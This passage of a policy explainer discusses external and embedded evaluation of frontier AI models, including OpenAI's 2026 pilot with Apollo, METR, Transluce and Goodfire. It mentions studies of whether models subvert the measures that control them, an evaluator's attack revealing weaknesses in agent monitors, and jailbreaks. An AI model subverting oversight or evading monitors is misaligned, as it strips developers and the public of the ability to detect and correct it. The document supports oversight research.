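| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible outputs; substantial information | Is a dangerous answer unlikely or practically impossible? Did the developer's own tests miss something? | What would further training bring out? |
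| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's inner workings, and the ability to train it further; comprehensive information | What could somebody who stole the weights do with them? | How does the company use and supervise the model? |

A model's output probabilities are useful because sampling can miss rare answers. If a model has a 1% chance of naming the right ingredient for a poison, ten attempts will all miss it about 90% of the time. An evaluator who can read the probabilities will see the 1% directly. This works best for short answers, because a long set of instructions can be worded correctly in many ways.

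Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 for exceptionally large advances or when the decision to deploy depends on the result. They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code, but this is their own reading, not the AI Office's.

Outside evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is too short even for the institute's light automated round, so more access wouldn't have helped much without more time.

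More access also creates risks. Evaluators could use output probabilities to work out design secrets such as the model's size, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a version that refuses nothing. Developers can reduce both risks with temporary accounts, logs of what evaluators do, and tools that let evaluators study a model's inner workings without copying its weights.

### Evaluators inside the company

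To find out whether employees read the alerts from a model's monitor, evaluators need to see the company at work, because even full access to the model won't show this. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators spend time with access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but OpenAI's own timeline supports it. Testing the final model would also not have shown how staff handled the June alert.

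*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic hosted the first such assessment in March 2026. A METR employee attacked part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. It is encouraging that one person did this in three weeks. The second was the six-day investigation at OpenAI that summer, in which the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

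In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Both promises left the terms open. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, sets five conditions:

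- **Independence:** evaluators keep editorial control, and AI companies don't own them, give them other significant business or make payment depend on their findings.
- **Different viewpoints:** each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, which may publish their disagreements.
- **Transparency:** evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
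- **Protection from retaliation:** unflattering findings don't lead to lawsuits or lost funding.
- **Access:** evaluators can see what senior employees doing comparable work can see, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, and can talk to relevant staff in private.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit from more of this work, but the independence conditions would also restrict those organisations. Protection from retaliation is easy to underrate, because even an evaluator with good access has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be invited back.

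### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them or their successors under control, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will look at whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

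METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. A second assessment would examine the monitors, but it depends on agreement about its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

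Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly formative because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it shouldn't count for much as outside scrutiny.

In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices in designing an embedded assessment. The table compares their recommendations with what the evaluators and OpenAI have disclosed.

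| Design choice | Recommendation | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring, security controls and permissions of internal agents, and alignment | Mainly alignment, with some work on monitoring |
| How to gather information | The same access as employees who do similar work; reasons for any refusal | Selected models, data and staff; evaluators can request more |
| How long | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
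| When | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | At agreed times |
| On what terms | Rights, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | Terms differ; Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves its embedded staff |
| What to publish | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | Two reports from Apollo; nothing public from Transluce about models in internal use only |
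| Where to take serious concerns | A senior safety employee, then the board; eventually a government body | For Transluce: OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce's publication terms are the most serious departure. Its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, but may publish only results about released models. Outsiders know least about internal models, which is a large part of the reason to embed evaluators. The board's committee will get Transluce's full findings, but the committee is part of the organisation under review.

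Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. Under a rule Zvi quotes, either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but the logs don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

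### Objections and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

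Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, so he isn't neutral, but few people know better what such investigators need. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

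OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and there is a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

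The reply is partly fair, because the field is new and a limited pilot with a published list of restrictions is much better than nothing. But the AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document its terms. The lack of an industry standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI fell short of the standard its own chief executive had set.

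The restriction on which staff an evaluator can talk to matters most. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an evaluator limited to a pre-approved list would have had to guess which OpenAI employees had seen part of the problem. An evaluator who could read internal messages and talk to anyone might have found it by accident.

Zvi welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check seems the most important addition for a second phase, since outsiders have few other ways to find out.

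According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said by December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, Apollo's reports should distinguish between finding no subversion and being unable to look for it. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, so its findings will come later.

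### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Better access is of limited use if companies ignore the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of companies' responses. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by governments, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard.

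The study covered 211 adverse findings, of which 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

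This doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings, because a company may repair a weakness without announcing it, sometimes for good reason, since describing the repair could help attackers. It may also have found the problem before outsiders did. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%, but outsiders still wouldn't know which ones. Casper also co-wrote *Audit Cards* and both papers on outside access, so he already favoured more scrutiny when he decided what counted as a proportionate response.

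The study therefore tells us little about what companies do, but it is strong evidence that the public usually can't tell. Developers could fix this with little effort. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and how it plans to do so, then report on its progress. An entry could be as short as "jailbreak reported on 4 May, blocked on 9 May, evaluator repeated the attack on 12 May and failed". The evaluator's repeat test is the most valuable part, because it doesn't rely on the developer's word.

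### What to publish, and to whom

There are good reasons to keep a small part of this information from the public. The dangerous parts are mostly test questions about weapons, the model's answers to them, and working jailbreaks. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of questions, the date, the interval, or who paid the evaluators.

ISED's guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand a result, but not enough to help with misuse. Trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer may need every detail of a weakness to repair it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the withheld details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and print that organisation's statement in the public report. This is useful because readers who can't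 see the questions themselves learn that somebody without a stake in the release has seen them.

Publishing a test's questions can also spoil it, because they can end up in later models' training data. ISED recommends withholding some questions and comparing a model's scores on the published and withheld ones. How many to withhold is unsettled, but a small number won't be enough to detect contamination. Suppose a model scores 90% on the published questions and 78% on the withheld ones. If the test's developer had randomly withheld 300 of 1,000 questions, the gap would almost certainly be real. If it had withheld 30 of 100, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Model developers can also use the published questions to generate similar practice material, so ISED thinks withholding questions would reduce contamination substantially only if the share were large.

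Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information. They may justify leaving out a detail of the training method, but not leaving out whether the filters were on during the test. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect specific interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only through a process with a time limit. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should disclose whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Otherwise, a developer could remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding and then dismiss the finding as unsupported.

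Embedding evaluators can even reduce the security risk, because they can read sensitive documents in the developer's offices without anyone sending copies outside. But they may also overhear things unrelated to the assessment, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry secrets between them. Vetting and a waiting period before working for a competitor would help. Banning conversations with most staff would too, but it would also prevent evaluators from learning about problems nobody has written down.

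When a developer withholds evidence from the public, somebody outside the company should still receive all of it and be able to act on it. A board committee can act on the evidence, but it is part of the company. A government institute with a right to the unredacted report would be better, provided it can keep the report secure and has the staff to read it.
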